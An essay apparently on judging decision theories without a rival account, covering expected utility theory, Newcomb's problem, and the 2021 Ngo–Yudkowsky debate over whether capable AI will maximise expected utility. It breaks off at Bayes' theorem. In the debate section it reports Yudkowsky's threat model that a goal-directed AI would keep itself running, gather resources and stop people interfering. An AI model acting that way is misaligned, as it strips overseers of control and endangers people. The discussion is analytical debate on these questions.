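# How to judge a decision theory when its critics offer no rival account

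## What a decision theory says and the ways it can be wrong

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and values bear on its choices. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Normative decision theory concerns how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and values. The orthodox view is expected utility theory, according to which an agent ought to choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

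Critics have attacked this doctrine on many grounds, often without saying what should replace it or where it will go wrong. People disagree about whether such objections count, and did so sharply in a 2021 exchange about expected utility theory. To judge this dispute, one needs to know what a decision theory claims, on what grounds, and about whom.

### Expected utility

A decision problem has three ingredients. Acts are the things the agent could do. States are the ways the world might be that lie outside the agent's control. Outcomes are what the agent ends up with, given an act and a state. The agent attaches a probability P to each state and a number u, the utility, to each outcome. The expected utility of an act a is then

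EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(outcome of a in s), summed over all states s.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with an umbrella. A walker thinks rain 60% likely. Carrying an umbrella is a nuisance but keeps her dry, and has a utility of 5 for her whatever the weather. Without the umbrella she gets 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

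Most contemporary decision theorists treat utility in this sense as a measure of preference, not of money or pleasure, and the preferences may be generous or selfish. But the numbers must represent more than a ranking. Suppose a second walker assigns 4 to carrying the umbrella, 2 to getting wet and 8 to walking dry and unburdened. She ranks the three outcomes exactly as the first walker does, yet for her leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The two walkers differ in how much they mind carrying the umbrella, and this shows in the gambles they would accept in its place. The first finds carrying it exactly as good as an even chance of a dry, unburdened walk and a soaking otherwise. The second finds it exactly as good as a gamble with the same outcomes but only a one-in-three chance of the dry walk.

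### Why anyone believes it

One argument for the formula appeals to the long run. If a gambler takes the same bet many times, and the trials are independent, her average gain per bet is overwhelmingly likely to settle near the bet's expected value. That makes the formula good advice for a casino, but less obviously for someone choosing a career or a spouse, since most people make those choices a few times at most.

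The more ambitious argument starts from conditions, or axioms, on preference:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A in the agent's eyes, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, then swapping A for B as one prize in a gamble, while leaving the rest of the gamble alone, never makes the gamble worse. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails".

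A more technical axiom, continuity, requires that when B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

All of these can be disputed. Completeness, for instance, is less mild than it looks. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), it requires a rational person to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

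In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in the lotteries as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that a longer list of axioms, applied to preferences over acts, yields a unique probability function for the agent as well as a utility function. Philosophers call such results representation theorems.

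These theorems establish that one *can describe* the agent as maximising expected utility, but not that the agent has those probabilities and utilities in its head, let alone that it multiplies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that the same preferences also fit a description on which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and the agent fails to maximise expected utility. We would then need a reason to prefer the first description. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise finds nothing in the theorems to indicate that the probabilities constructed from preferences match the agent's degrees of belief.

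The theorems also do not show that a rational agent must obey the axioms, or that any actual agent does. Those are separate premises that need their own defence. A critic can reject the independence axiom and still accept von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof.

The axioms may also forbid less than they seem to. Suppose an agent prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. These preferences seem to violate transitivity, but the circle disappears if a is redescribed as two different outcomes, "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c". Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, explains that if this move is always available, transitivity doesn't really restrict anyone's preferences. John Broome's remedy is to add that rationality requires indifference between certain outcomes, so that some redescriptions make no difference. That may well work, but a charge of intransitivity then depends on a prior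 view about which outcomes count as the same.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

In the umbrella example, taking an umbrella does not affect the weather or give the walker any new evidence about it. In other cases, an act is evidence about a state that it does not cause, and decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in the formula.

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted one-boxing. She has already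 made her prediction and left.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For simplicity, let utility equal dollars, and let the predictor be right 99% of the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers alike.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** recommends the act that the agent would most like to learn they had chosen. It calculates each act's expected value using the probability of each state conditional on that act. One-boxing is strong evidence of a full box, so its value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing is strong evidence of an empty box, so its value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and EDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

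**Causal decision theory (CDT)** recommends the act that would cause the best results in expectation. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box, so the probability that it is full, x, must be the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × x. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × x + $1,000 × (1 − x), which comes to $1,000,000 × x + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more whatever x is, so CDT recommends it however accurate the predictor is.

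**Functional decision theory (FDT)**, Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, recommends choosing as if one were fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum though neither affects the other. An agent who follows FDT therefore takes only the opaque box, because she considers just two scenarios, one in which she takes that box alone and it is 99% likely to be full, and one in which she takes both boxes and it is 99% likely to be empty.

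FDT and EDT give the same answer about these boxes, but they differ in a hypothetical world where smoking is harmless and an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer. An agent in this world would enjoy a cigarette but cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Under the standard version of EDT, she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has it. Under CDT, she should smoke, because abstaining cannot remove a lesion. FDT gives the same answer as CDT because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so there is no second copy of her decision procedure whose output her choice could determine.

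EDT, CDT and FDT are all versions of expected utility theory. Their followers maximise the same kind of sum but disagree about how to suppose that one performs an act. The axioms do not settle this disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, James Joyce proved a general representation theorem in 1999 that yields either the causal or the evidential theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities. An objection to two-boxing is therefore an objection to CDT, not to maximising expected utility.

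### Four uses of a decision theory

So far the formula has served as advice, but people also use decision theories for other purposes. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, lists guiding one's own actions and assessing, predicting and explaining other people's. Four uses matter most for judging objections.

A theory can serve as a norm for choice, on which the walker *ought* to take the umbrella whether or not she does. It can serve as a description of people, on which walkers generally take their umbrellas when the calculation favors doing so. It can serve as a prediction that an agent good enough at getting what it wants will choose roughly as the theory requires, whatever ordinary walkers do. It can also serve as a design, since an engineer could build a machine to compute expected utilities and act on the result. The descriptive and predictive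 uses each rest on an application claim, the empirical claim that a decision theory describes some class of real agents well.

Expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about people's decisions in many real situations, a finding for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. How much this finding counts against the theory depends on what the theory is for. It directly contradicts the theory as a description of people. By itself, it does very little to undermine the theory as a norm, just as people's mistakes in long division don't show that arithmetic is wrong. If the theory is a prediction about capable agents, the finding's force depends on whether the departures shrink as agents become more capable, which evidence about ordinary human choices doesn't show. An engineer who uses the theory to design a machine can ignore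 the finding unless she wants the machine to choose as people do.

A defender can exploit the same gaps. Someone who responds to the experimental evidence by claiming that the theory is only about how people should choose, but later uses it to predict how they will choose, has not answered the objection.

### Criterion and procedure

Another distinction applies to all four uses. A criterion of right choice states what makes a choice right, while a decision procedure is a series of steps for making a choice. Expected utility theory could be a correct criterion even if nobody should ever calculate an expected utility.

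In the umbrella example, the first walker's utilities make taking the umbrella better whenever the chance of rain exceeds one half. She can satisfy the criterion every time, without thinking about utilities, by following the rule "take it if rain is more likely than not". The second walker should take the umbrella only when the chance of rain exceeds two thirds, so she would be wrong to follow the same rule on a day with a 60% chance. Whether a procedure is good depends on who is using it and what else they could manage. Thoma observes that expected utility theory might be a good normative theory and a bad guide to action, if most people estimate their expected utilities badly and do better with simpler rules. The complaint that nobody can do these sums before a walk is therefore a fair objection to the theory as a procedure, but not as a criterion.

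The two differ more in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent learns a day in advance that she will meet the predictor, and can bind herself now to take one box. Her commitment can influence the prediction because it comes first. If the predictor detects such commitments as accurately as usual, CDT assigns a value of $990,000 to binding herself and $11,000 to remaining a two-boxer. EDT assigns the same values to one-boxing and two-boxing when she is in front of the boxes, but CDT rejects them at that point. So CDT recommends becoming a one-boxer today, and taking both boxes tomorrow if she hasn't.

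Some causal decision theorists accept this without concern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. Someone with this view can believe that CDT is the true criterion of right choice and still decline to build a machine that runs it. Yudkowsky and Soares find the view unacceptable because they expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. The two sides disagree about whether a criterion of right choice must also be a procedure one would want to run. Until a critic argues that it must, the poor performance of CDT agents against predictors counts against CDT as a design but not as a criterion.

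Someone who says "expected utility theory is wrong" could therefore mean that it is wrong about what people ought to do, what they or more capable agents will do, or what an engineer should build. They might also offer a better theory, an account of where the errors will fall, a single awkward case, or nothing further. We therefore need to decide what an objection must contain to count.

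## The 2021 dispute over expected utility theory and its two demands

In September 2021 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a series of typed conversations about the dangers of advanced AI. Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, moderated. Ngo and Yudkowsky published the transcript of their 14 September session that November. Much of it concerns expected utility theory, and whether Ngo, who doubted the theory but had no alternative to offer, had given Yudkowsky any reason to doubt it too. The argument continued in the comments, and both men took part.

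### What was at stake

Ngo and Yudkowsky were debating how future AI systems would choose, not how a person ought to choose. Yudkowsky held that an AI system capable enough to change the course of history will, by default, choose roughly as expected utility theory requires. On his view, it will assign weights to outcomes and to the ways events might unfold, and multiply the two to decide how to act. He often calls this "consequentialism", but he does not mean the ethical doctrine.

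Much of his pessimism about AI depends on this claim. A system that consistently steers towards some outcome has reason to keep running, gather resources and stop people from interfering, almost whatever the outcome is. If people want a different outcome, they are an obstacle to the system. A system that mostly followed habits, or pursued its goals only within narrow limits, would not be alarming for the same reason.

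Ngo suspected that expected utility theory might describe capable AI badly. When Yudkowsky asked what he expected instead, Ngo said that there was a broad range of possibilities in which Yudkowsky was wrong, and that he had mostly been trying to clarify Yudkowsky's models rather than make claims of his own. So he had no rival account. He was making an undercutting objection, which removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false.

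### Apollo and the missing predictions

Ngo asked whether expected utility theory's predictive successes in economics were important evidence for it. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Humans evolved to survive on the savanna, yet they also went to the moon. He thinks this happened because the pattern that makes human behaviour effective is simple, and simple patterns carry over to circumstances very different from those that produced them.

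Apollo does show that competence can generalize very far, but it is weaker evidence for expected utility theory in particular. Kahneman and Tversky found that human choices often depart from the theory, so apparently an agent can depart from it fairly often and still reach the moon. Yudkowsky could reply that the departures are minor and the general pattern is what matters, but he would need a further argument for that.

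Ngo had asked for successful predictions from expected utility theory. Yudkowsky admitted that few could be credited to it, and blamed this on shallower ideas that had made the same predictions first. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. He thinks no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, yet a critic will say that everyone already knew it. Ngo accepted that most of what a deep theory predicts will already be known. But he pointed out that people have also derived novel predictions from evolutionary theory, and asked what novel predictions expected utility theory had produced.

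Ngo wanted a successful *advance prediction*, meaning one that someone states before knowing the result, that nobody built into the theory to fit that result, and that then comes true. Yudkowsky offered some candidates. One was that if a regulation stops someone who wants money from making it in one way, they will look for another way that gets around the regulation, but nobody needed the theory to expect this. Another was that an AI trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to weight outcomes, weight the paths that lead to them, and roughly multiply these weights when it divides limited resources between conflicting plans. This was a substantive claim about how such systems work inside, but in 2021 nobody had confirmed it.

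Yudkowsky then asked a fair question. The theory, as he understands it, says that people want things to different degrees, expect things to different degrees, and combine the two when they choose. If that is true, what striking prediction should it make that no other theory could? Ngo replied that deep theories tend to give insight in unexpected areas, and that he didn't yet know whether this one was deep. He considered arithmetic and probability deep. When asked for a novel prediction from probability, he named most applications of the central limit theorem, which says roughly that averages of many independent quantities follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that he could then count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a prediction, including rules for when to stop searching and accept an offer, but that this seemed too easy and had little to do with what goes on inside an advanced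 AI. Ngo found such examples better than nothing, but still unsatisfying.

Yudkowsky claimed less certainty than physics allows. If the dispute had been about thermodynamics, he said, he would simply have told Ngo that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who tries to work out which way is north and walks that way, less confidently than if he had a map. Ngo did not object to acting under such uncertainty, but he did object that Yudkowsky was ignoring a warning sign that had often proved valuable in the past.

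### dxu's demand for a failure model

A commenter called dxu, who mostly sided with Yudkowsky, could not tell how Ngo thought expected utility theory would fail. dxu wrote that without a strong model of the theory's likely failures, asking why it had not made successful advance predictions had little force. A critic can provide such a *failure model* without a rival account, by specifying where and in which direction the theory will go wrong. dxu also wanted Ngo to explain why a lack of surprising applications would indicate a problem with a theory.

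The argument seems to run as follows:

1. The case for applying expected utility theory to capable AI is strong on its own terms.
2. When a claim has a strong case behind it, an objection should lower our confidence much only if it comes with a failure model.
3. The complaint that the theory has made no successful advance predictions comes with no failure model.
4. Therefore, that complaint should not much lower our confidence in applying the theory to capable AI.

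Ngo accepts premise 3, and told dxu outright that he had no such model to give. He rejects premise 1 because he doesn't think Yudkowsky has established anything that strong. He also rejects premise 2 as a general rule about the burden of proof.

dxu defended premise 2 with thermodynamics. The conservation of energy follows from a symmetry in the laws of physics, by a result called Noether's theorem. Someone who understands this can no longer coherently imagine our universe with the same laws but without conservation of energy. A critic would have to find a flaw in the derivation or show that the laws lack the symmetry. Remarks about the theory's track record would do neither, so dxu thinks that the direct case for thermodynamics more or less screens them off.

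That account fits thermodynamics but not expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's derivation is just as sound, but physicists have extensively tested the symmetry behind energy conservation, and nobody had comparable evidence that future AI systems will satisfy completeness or independence. The theorem supports claims about those systems only if they satisfy its axioms, and a critic can point out that this hasn't been shown without knowing which axiom will fail.

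Yudkowsky had made a demand like dxu's earlier in the session. In his older writings, he had written a lot about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so gets better at improving it. AI then advanced quickly because researchers instead applied far more computing power to neural networks. Ngo concluded that powerful abstractions get messier when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky replied that you learn very little from this truism unless you can predict, from the messiness alone, which way other quantities will shift. Ngo thought he could predict a direction, namely that the abstraction would be less likely to apply.

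Yudkowsky and Ngo are talking about different quantities. Yudkowsky's point is that if the walker with the umbrella learns that her weather model is unreliable, she still doesn't know whether to expect more rain than it forecast or less. But if the model had made her 99% sure of rain, and she had no other reason to expect it, she should now be less sure. That is enough for Ngo, who was trying only to lower confidence in one forecast of what AI will be like, not to make his own.

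Someone who loses confidence in expected utility theory should presumably fall back on whatever they would believe without it, and Yudkowsky has a strong reply to this. He pointed out that we have only two major examples of general-purpose optimisers to learn from, natural selection and human beings. Someone who claims to give up on theory out of modesty will still make forecasts, using some other theory that they haven't stated. He also suspected Ngo of raising his standard selectively. Ngo had asked him about an essay by the researcher Paul Christiano on how fast AI would take off, and Yudkowsky wondered whether Ngo had thought to ask what detailed predictions the theories in that essay had made. If none of the competing theories has passed Ngo's test, failing it is no reason to prefer one of them, though it may be a reason to be less sure of all of them.

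Yudkowsky also denied that recursive self-improvement was a case of an abstraction failing. A company may have a good plan for serving a million users but go under before it needs the plan, because it could not hire enough programmers to build the product. Similarly, he thinks his argument about self-improving AI was correct, but something else happened first. Ngo answered that anyone who uses such an argument to predict the future must also assume that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed.

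This is a substantial concession, since one can doubt that premise without knowing what will intervene. Yudkowsky replied that he had already allowed for surprises. He put the chance that a surprise would save humanity below 10%, partly because he thought humanity was unprepared to take advantage of it. He saw no reason to expect a surprise in this particular place, and compared hoping for one to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. That answers someone who counts on a particular rescue, but Ngo claimed only that surprises in general make the premise less secure.

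When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed in a later session, they partly exchanged positions. Yudkowsky now suggested that knowing almost any specifics about how AI works would predictably move a person away from estimates based on analogies with biology. Ngo offered himself as a counterexample. He had once found it fairly compelling that AI would leap ahead because humans had leapt ahead of chimpanzees. Learning the details made him less convinced, since the human leap owed a lot to a sharp cultural shift that AI training will not repeat. Yudkowsky mentioned other differences that favour AI, such as the ease of running more of it, but said he did not know how to make the general argument for the question Ngo cared about. It is evidently hard for either side to predict which way an estimate is wrong just from knowing that it leaves out details.

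### Ngo's demand for advance predictions

Ngo explained to dxu why he had no model of how expected utility theory goes wrong about AI. He thought the hardest part was getting to a theory definite enough to be wrong, since most attempts to unify very different phenomena are too vague or ambiguous for that. Expected utility theory is well defined in a few artificial settings, but he questioned whether it is still a theory outside them or only a set of intuitions about how to stretch the formalism. He said much the same of functional decision theory. He compared dxu's request to asking how fluid dynamics goes wrong about the economy. Money does flow and markets can be turbulent, but fluid dynamics makes no prediction about the economy that could be corrected. Ngo called this analogy exaggerated, because he does think there is something important in Yudkowsky's idea. He wanted evidence that it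 was more than an evocative metaphor, and thought advance predictions were one of the best kinds.

Ngo also thought dxu's rule would admit too many theories. If we must accept a grand theory until we can say how it fails, we must also accept others, such as the theory that AI is the next stage of capitalism and the one that links self-improving AI to cultural evolution. Ngo was happy to call all of these useful lenses, but a useful lens can't support a confident forecast of catastrophe, which is what Yudkowsky was using his theory to do.

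Another commenter replied that bad grand theories are easy to refute because counterexamples come to mind at once. For instance, an AI that kills everybody would hardly count as more capitalism. Ngo doubted that this example would trouble a believer in the theory, who could call it the latest proof that capitalism is growing more destructive, or agree with Marx that capitalism contains the seeds of its own destruction.

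Something similar had happened in the transcript when Ngo imagined an agent turning down money out of a sense of honour. Yudkowsky said that honour might be a concept that helps to steer towards some destination. Ngo objected that people often don't see their principles this way, and gave the instinct not to kill as an example. Yudkowsky called this a defect in people's insight into their own consequentialist structure, not a departure from it. He may be right, but it would help to know what a departure would look like. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows that whatever an agent does, we can describe it as maximising a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those actions and 0 to all others. So unless we restrict the utilities, the claim that an agent will maximise expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour.

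Here is Ngo's argument in steps:

1. Outside observers should rely on a theory in an unfamiliar domain only if they have evidence that it is well defined there, and not a metaphor that its holder can fit to any outcome.
2. Its fit with facts already known is not enough, because people can make a metaphor fit those too.
3. So observers need either a full explanation of the theory or successful advance predictions.
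4. For expected utility theory as applied to advanced AI, they have neither.
5. Therefore, they should not rely on it there.

Yudkowsky rejected premise 2. He insisted that some theories predict the past better than others if one derives the predictions validly, and that only invalid derivations can make any theory fit anything. Ngo answered that the dispute was about whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions validly. I think both are right, because old facts can strongly support a theory, but only for someone who can check the derivation.

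On premise 4, Yudkowsky admitted that the predictions he had in mind were not advance predictions. Another researcher, John Wentworth, proposed an advance prediction in the comments about how bacteria manage their chemical resources. Ngo welcomed it as a useful example, but nobody had yet checked it.

I don't think Ngo's point about capitalism refutes dxu's argument. dxu's rule protects only claims that already have a strong case, and dxu could say that the capitalist theory of AI has none. But then dxu's argument depends on whether Yudkowsky's claim has a strong case, which is what Ngo was asking. Demanding a failure model cannot settle that question, because the demand is justified only if the claim already has a strong case.

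### Probability theory and Newtonian gravity

Yudkowsky gave his considered reply in the comments, where he told Ngo that he was grouping together two very different kinds of idea. Newtonian gravity is an empirical theory, and it made a famous advance prediction that led astronomers to Neptune. Probability theory is also a powerful idea, so people feel that it should have a similar success, and when they can't find one they settle for something like the central limit theorem. But probability theory is a body of valid reasoning, and we trust it for reasons other than advance predictions. Yudkowsky imagined someone demanding that Newton show some valuable object his calculus had produced, as one might of an alchemist, instead of asking how he knew that the calculus matched the motions of the planets. He thought that Ngo should be asking how we know that the real thing ends up close to the abstraction,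 rather than whether the abstraction is powerful.

This is correct about expected utility theory as mathematics, since no experiment will refute a representation theorem. But the dispute was about applying the theory, and Yudkowsky's own question, whether the real thing ends up close to the abstraction, is empirical. So he still has to give evidence, and his distinction implies that it must be about AI systems and how they choose.

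Ngo instead wanted to know whether the abstraction made sense before asking whether AI will resemble it. For him, hearing Yudkowsky call something a prediction of his theory was much like hearing the investor George Soros call it a prediction of "reflexivity", Soros's theory of how beliefs and markets affect each other. He could not check the claim, because the concept was in someone else's head. The application of calculus to mechanics is so clearly defined that this kind of confusion is unlikely. He placed evolution between these two cases. It is partly an abstraction and partly an empirical discovery, and people easily get confused when they extend it to culture.

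Ngo added that the most reliable remedy would be for Yudkowsky to explain the full abstraction. He asked for advance predictions as a backup because explaining it had proved so difficult. Yudkowsky had said in the transcript that people would have to do exercises to grasp his concept of utility, and that he didn't know how to prescribe them. One possible exercise was to work out, a few dozen times, how to drain money from agents who seem to violate the theory.

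### Does the holder of a theory need the same evidence?

The commenter who trusted in quick counterexamples thought that Yudkowsky and Ngo should perhaps believe different things if only Yudkowsky has done the exercises. In the commenter's view, someone who has a good track record and strong intuitions about how to extend a principle, and who seems to understand how it works better than others do, should trust those intuitions and assume they are not a crackpot. The commenter granted that a crackpot would reason the same way. But scientists often have to arrive at a hypothesis before any of its predictions have succeeded, so some good reasoning must happen before then.

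Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his intuitions, but asked what outside observers should believe when they don't have time to absorb and evaluate those intuitions. Such observers know only that an intelligent person reports a deep insight, and many intelligent people have reported deep insights that were worthless. An advance prediction helps because observers can check it without having the insight.

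Yudkowsky suspected that Ngo really wanted a public show of humility, which Yudkowsky thought would be wasted effort. Ngo denied this and compared his request to asking people to bet on their claims. He told dxu that he was defending a kind of rigour that is valuable even if you are the only person in the world.

This last remark fits awkwardly with his concession about intuitions. If the rigour is valuable to someone working alone, Yudkowsky needs it too. Ngo has two arguments. The first is that outsiders cannot see what Yudkowsky sees. The second, which he made in the transcript, is that people who find an elegant theory tend to overestimate how strongly the known data favour it, and that clever people have been dramatically wrong in this way. Yudkowsky accepted that the second argument applies to him as much as to anyone, and said that he adjusted his confidence for it and moved on. It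 is hard to tell from outside whether he adjusted enough, because he declined to put precise numbers on his hopes.

### Ngo's later work on agency

At the end of the session, Ngo said he had not changed his mind much. He expected his opinions to shift as he thought over Yudkowsky's, though probably not most of the way toward them. He has since begun to build a rival account.

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo recalled his earlier argument that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic, until the AIs single-mindedly maximise something of no value to us. Yudkowsky feared something similar. But Ngo now said this might not happen, because people might try to prevent it, and so might the AIs themselves, to protect the goals they already have.

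In 2025 Ngo gave a fuller sketch of where he thinks expected utility maximisation would do badly, though he called it very productive in simple settings, especially for single choices from a fixed list of options. He argued that the theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, whereas real agents build both out of the same concepts, so both change when the concepts do. Agents also often act on habits they learned by trial and error, without knowing why the habits work. These remarks begin to supply the failure model that dxu had asked for four years earlier. They suggest looking for failures in agents that are still learning and in long sequences of choices.

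Ngo's alternative is to think of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, each of them perhaps a coalition in turn. He illustrates the need for it with two expected utility maximisers, Alice and Bob, who each care only about how much cake they get and want to merge into a single agent. Let there be one cake, of which Alice gets a share *a* and Bob the rest, 1 − *a*. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which needs some plausible-looking assumptions, a merged agent that maximises expected utility must maximise a weighted average of their utilities:

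*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*) = (2*w* − 1)*a* + (1 − *w*)

The merged agent prefers to give Alice the whole cake if *w* is more than one half, and Bob the whole cake if *w* is less. If *w* is exactly one half, it doesn't care who gets what. It can't prefer to toss a coin for the cake, because the expected utility of a toss always lies between those of its two prizes. A merged agent that did prefer the toss, out of fairness, would violate the independence axiom. Ngo follows the researcher Scott Garrabrant in counting this against the axiom, and proposes that coalitions adopt procedures in which honesty is each member's best strategy, such as "I cut, you choose".

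One reader objected that an Alice who cares only about the expected amount of cake would gladly join an agent that gives cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, because before she knows who that is, she can expect more cake than she would get alone. Ngo admitted that he had phrased the example lazily, but replied that such an agent would reward members for lying about their costs, and that the losers would want to back out of the deal. Another reader argued that a merger that captures every possible gain always produces an expected utility maximiser. If so, coalitions are a stage on the way to the agents that Yudkowsky described, rather than an alternative to them.

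Ngo called his work on coalitional agency vague and tentative, and was looking for collaborators to make it rigorous. By the standard he applied to Yudkowsky in 2021, there is not yet reason to trust it either. He has also been demanding of other alternatives, such as shard theory, which holds that an agent's values are a collection of separate influences, or shards. Its advocates offer it in opposition to the picture of a rational maximiser. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Ngo complained that they were so determined to rebut that picture that they ignored the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards.

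Ngo has not given up on deep theories. He writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics and politics can inform technical work on AI, and that his research has turned to more foundational questions than he had expected. He still disputes that expected utility theory already contains those principles. In the later 2021 session, Yudkowsky took the abilities of the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for the outlook of the AI researcher Dario Amodei, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction about them. Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky himself had made any advance predictions between about 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached human generality. Yudkowsky said that none especially came to mind, and that on his model of the future he was not supposed to know such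 things.

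## Whether an objection needs a rival theory

Richard Ngo had no theory to replace expected utility theory, and dxu asked him to at least explain how it would fail. Many economists and some philosophers would have asked him for a replacement, since they hold that only a better theory can defeat a theory. If they are right, most objections to expected utility theory fail, however good they are, because they don't offer a better theory.

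### The economists' saying

The usual slogan is "it takes a theory to beat a theory". Its best-known use is in the economist George Stigler's Nobel lecture, *The Process and Progress of Economics* (1982), where he called it the fundamental rule of scientific combat. Stigler was defending an economic theory of regulation that he admitted was still rather primitive. He thought people would keep using the theory until sceptics could point to another successful way of studying regulation. Munger (2022), in *It Takes a Model to Beat a Model*, quotes the same words from the 1987 edition of Stigler's textbook, which adds that economists should use a theory that is right 51% of the time until a better one comes along. Munger also quotes the macroeconomist Thomas Sargent, who wrote in 2011 that he followed the same rule, with "model" in place of "theory".

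Lawyers took up the saying too. *It Takes a Theory to Beat a Theory*, by the legal theorist Lawrence Solum (2012), traces the saying's first appearance in legal writing to a 1983 article by Richard Epstein. Solum points out that people use it to make quite different claims. Stigler's claim was about explanation. Justice Antonin Scalia made a practical claim when he defended originalism, the view that judges should follow the Constitution's original meaning. He argued that a judge has to decide the case somehow, so telling her to be a "non-originalist" does not help. Others use the saying to make a claim about norms, for example to insist that only a better theory of justice can displace John Rawls's.

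The idea that an objection needs a rival theory is partly a description of who wins arguments. Munger discusses the Austrian school of economists, who object that aggregates such as national output and the price level have no stable relations for a model to capture. He thinks they are largely correct. They still lost the policy debate, because governments felt they had to have a model and the Austrians said nobody could write one down. It would be odd to conclude from this that the Austrians were wrong about the economy.

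### Lakatos and Kuhn

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued for the stronger claim, starting from the observation that no experiment contradicts a theory by itself. In an example from Lakatos (1968), *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the positions of some distant planets, measured with a radio telescope, are inconsistent with our best theory of gravity. We could blame the theory of gravity, but we could equally blame the theory of radio optics used to work out the positions, or suppose that some unseen body is disturbing the planets. A determined defender can always save a theory by changing some other assumption.

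Lakatos concluded that a clash with experiment is never enough. In his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he counts a theory T as falsified if and only if someone has proposed another theory, T′, that meets three conditions:

- T′ predicts new facts, which T makes improbable or even rules out.
- T′ explains whatever T successfully explained.
- Some of the new predictions of T′ have been confirmed.

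Lakatos's favourite case is the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers knew this for decades but kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one. Until a better theory arrives, according to Lakatos, a refutation shows "nothing but the poverty of our imagination in providing a rescue hypothesis".

Thomas Kuhn reached a similar conclusion in *The Response to Crisis*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the shared framework of theory, methods and model solutions within which scientists do research. He held that once a field has its first paradigm, nobody can do research there without one, so anyone who rejects a paradigm without accepting another gives up science. This may well be true of research, but a scientist can stop believing a theory and keep working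 with it because she has no alternative, and Kuhn's argument gives her no reason to believe it again.

Lakatos also allows the critic more than the slogan does, because his 1968 paper separates refuting a theory from rejecting it. A refutation shows that the body of science urgently needs revising "in some yet unspecified way", but it doesn't justify rejecting the theory. Critics who offer no rival theory are often trying to say that this kind of revision is needed.

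Lakatos also set a standard for judging amendments made to save a theory from objections. An amendment is progressive if the amended theory predicts new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. A critic can apply this standard without a rival theory, because it compares the amended theory with its predecessor. Suppose a defender of expected utility theory answers every apparent exception by redescribing the outcomes, so that someone who refuses money out of honour is said to be buying honour. If the redescription yields no new prediction about what the agent will do next, a critic can call the amendment degenerating by Lakatos's standard.

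### The argument from Bayes' theorem

A more precise case for needing a rival comes from probability theory. Suppose that T is a theory and E is some evidence that looks bad for it. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that we should assign to T after learning E:

P(T given E) = P(T) × P(E given T) / [P(T) × P(E given T) + P(not-T) × P(E given not-T)]

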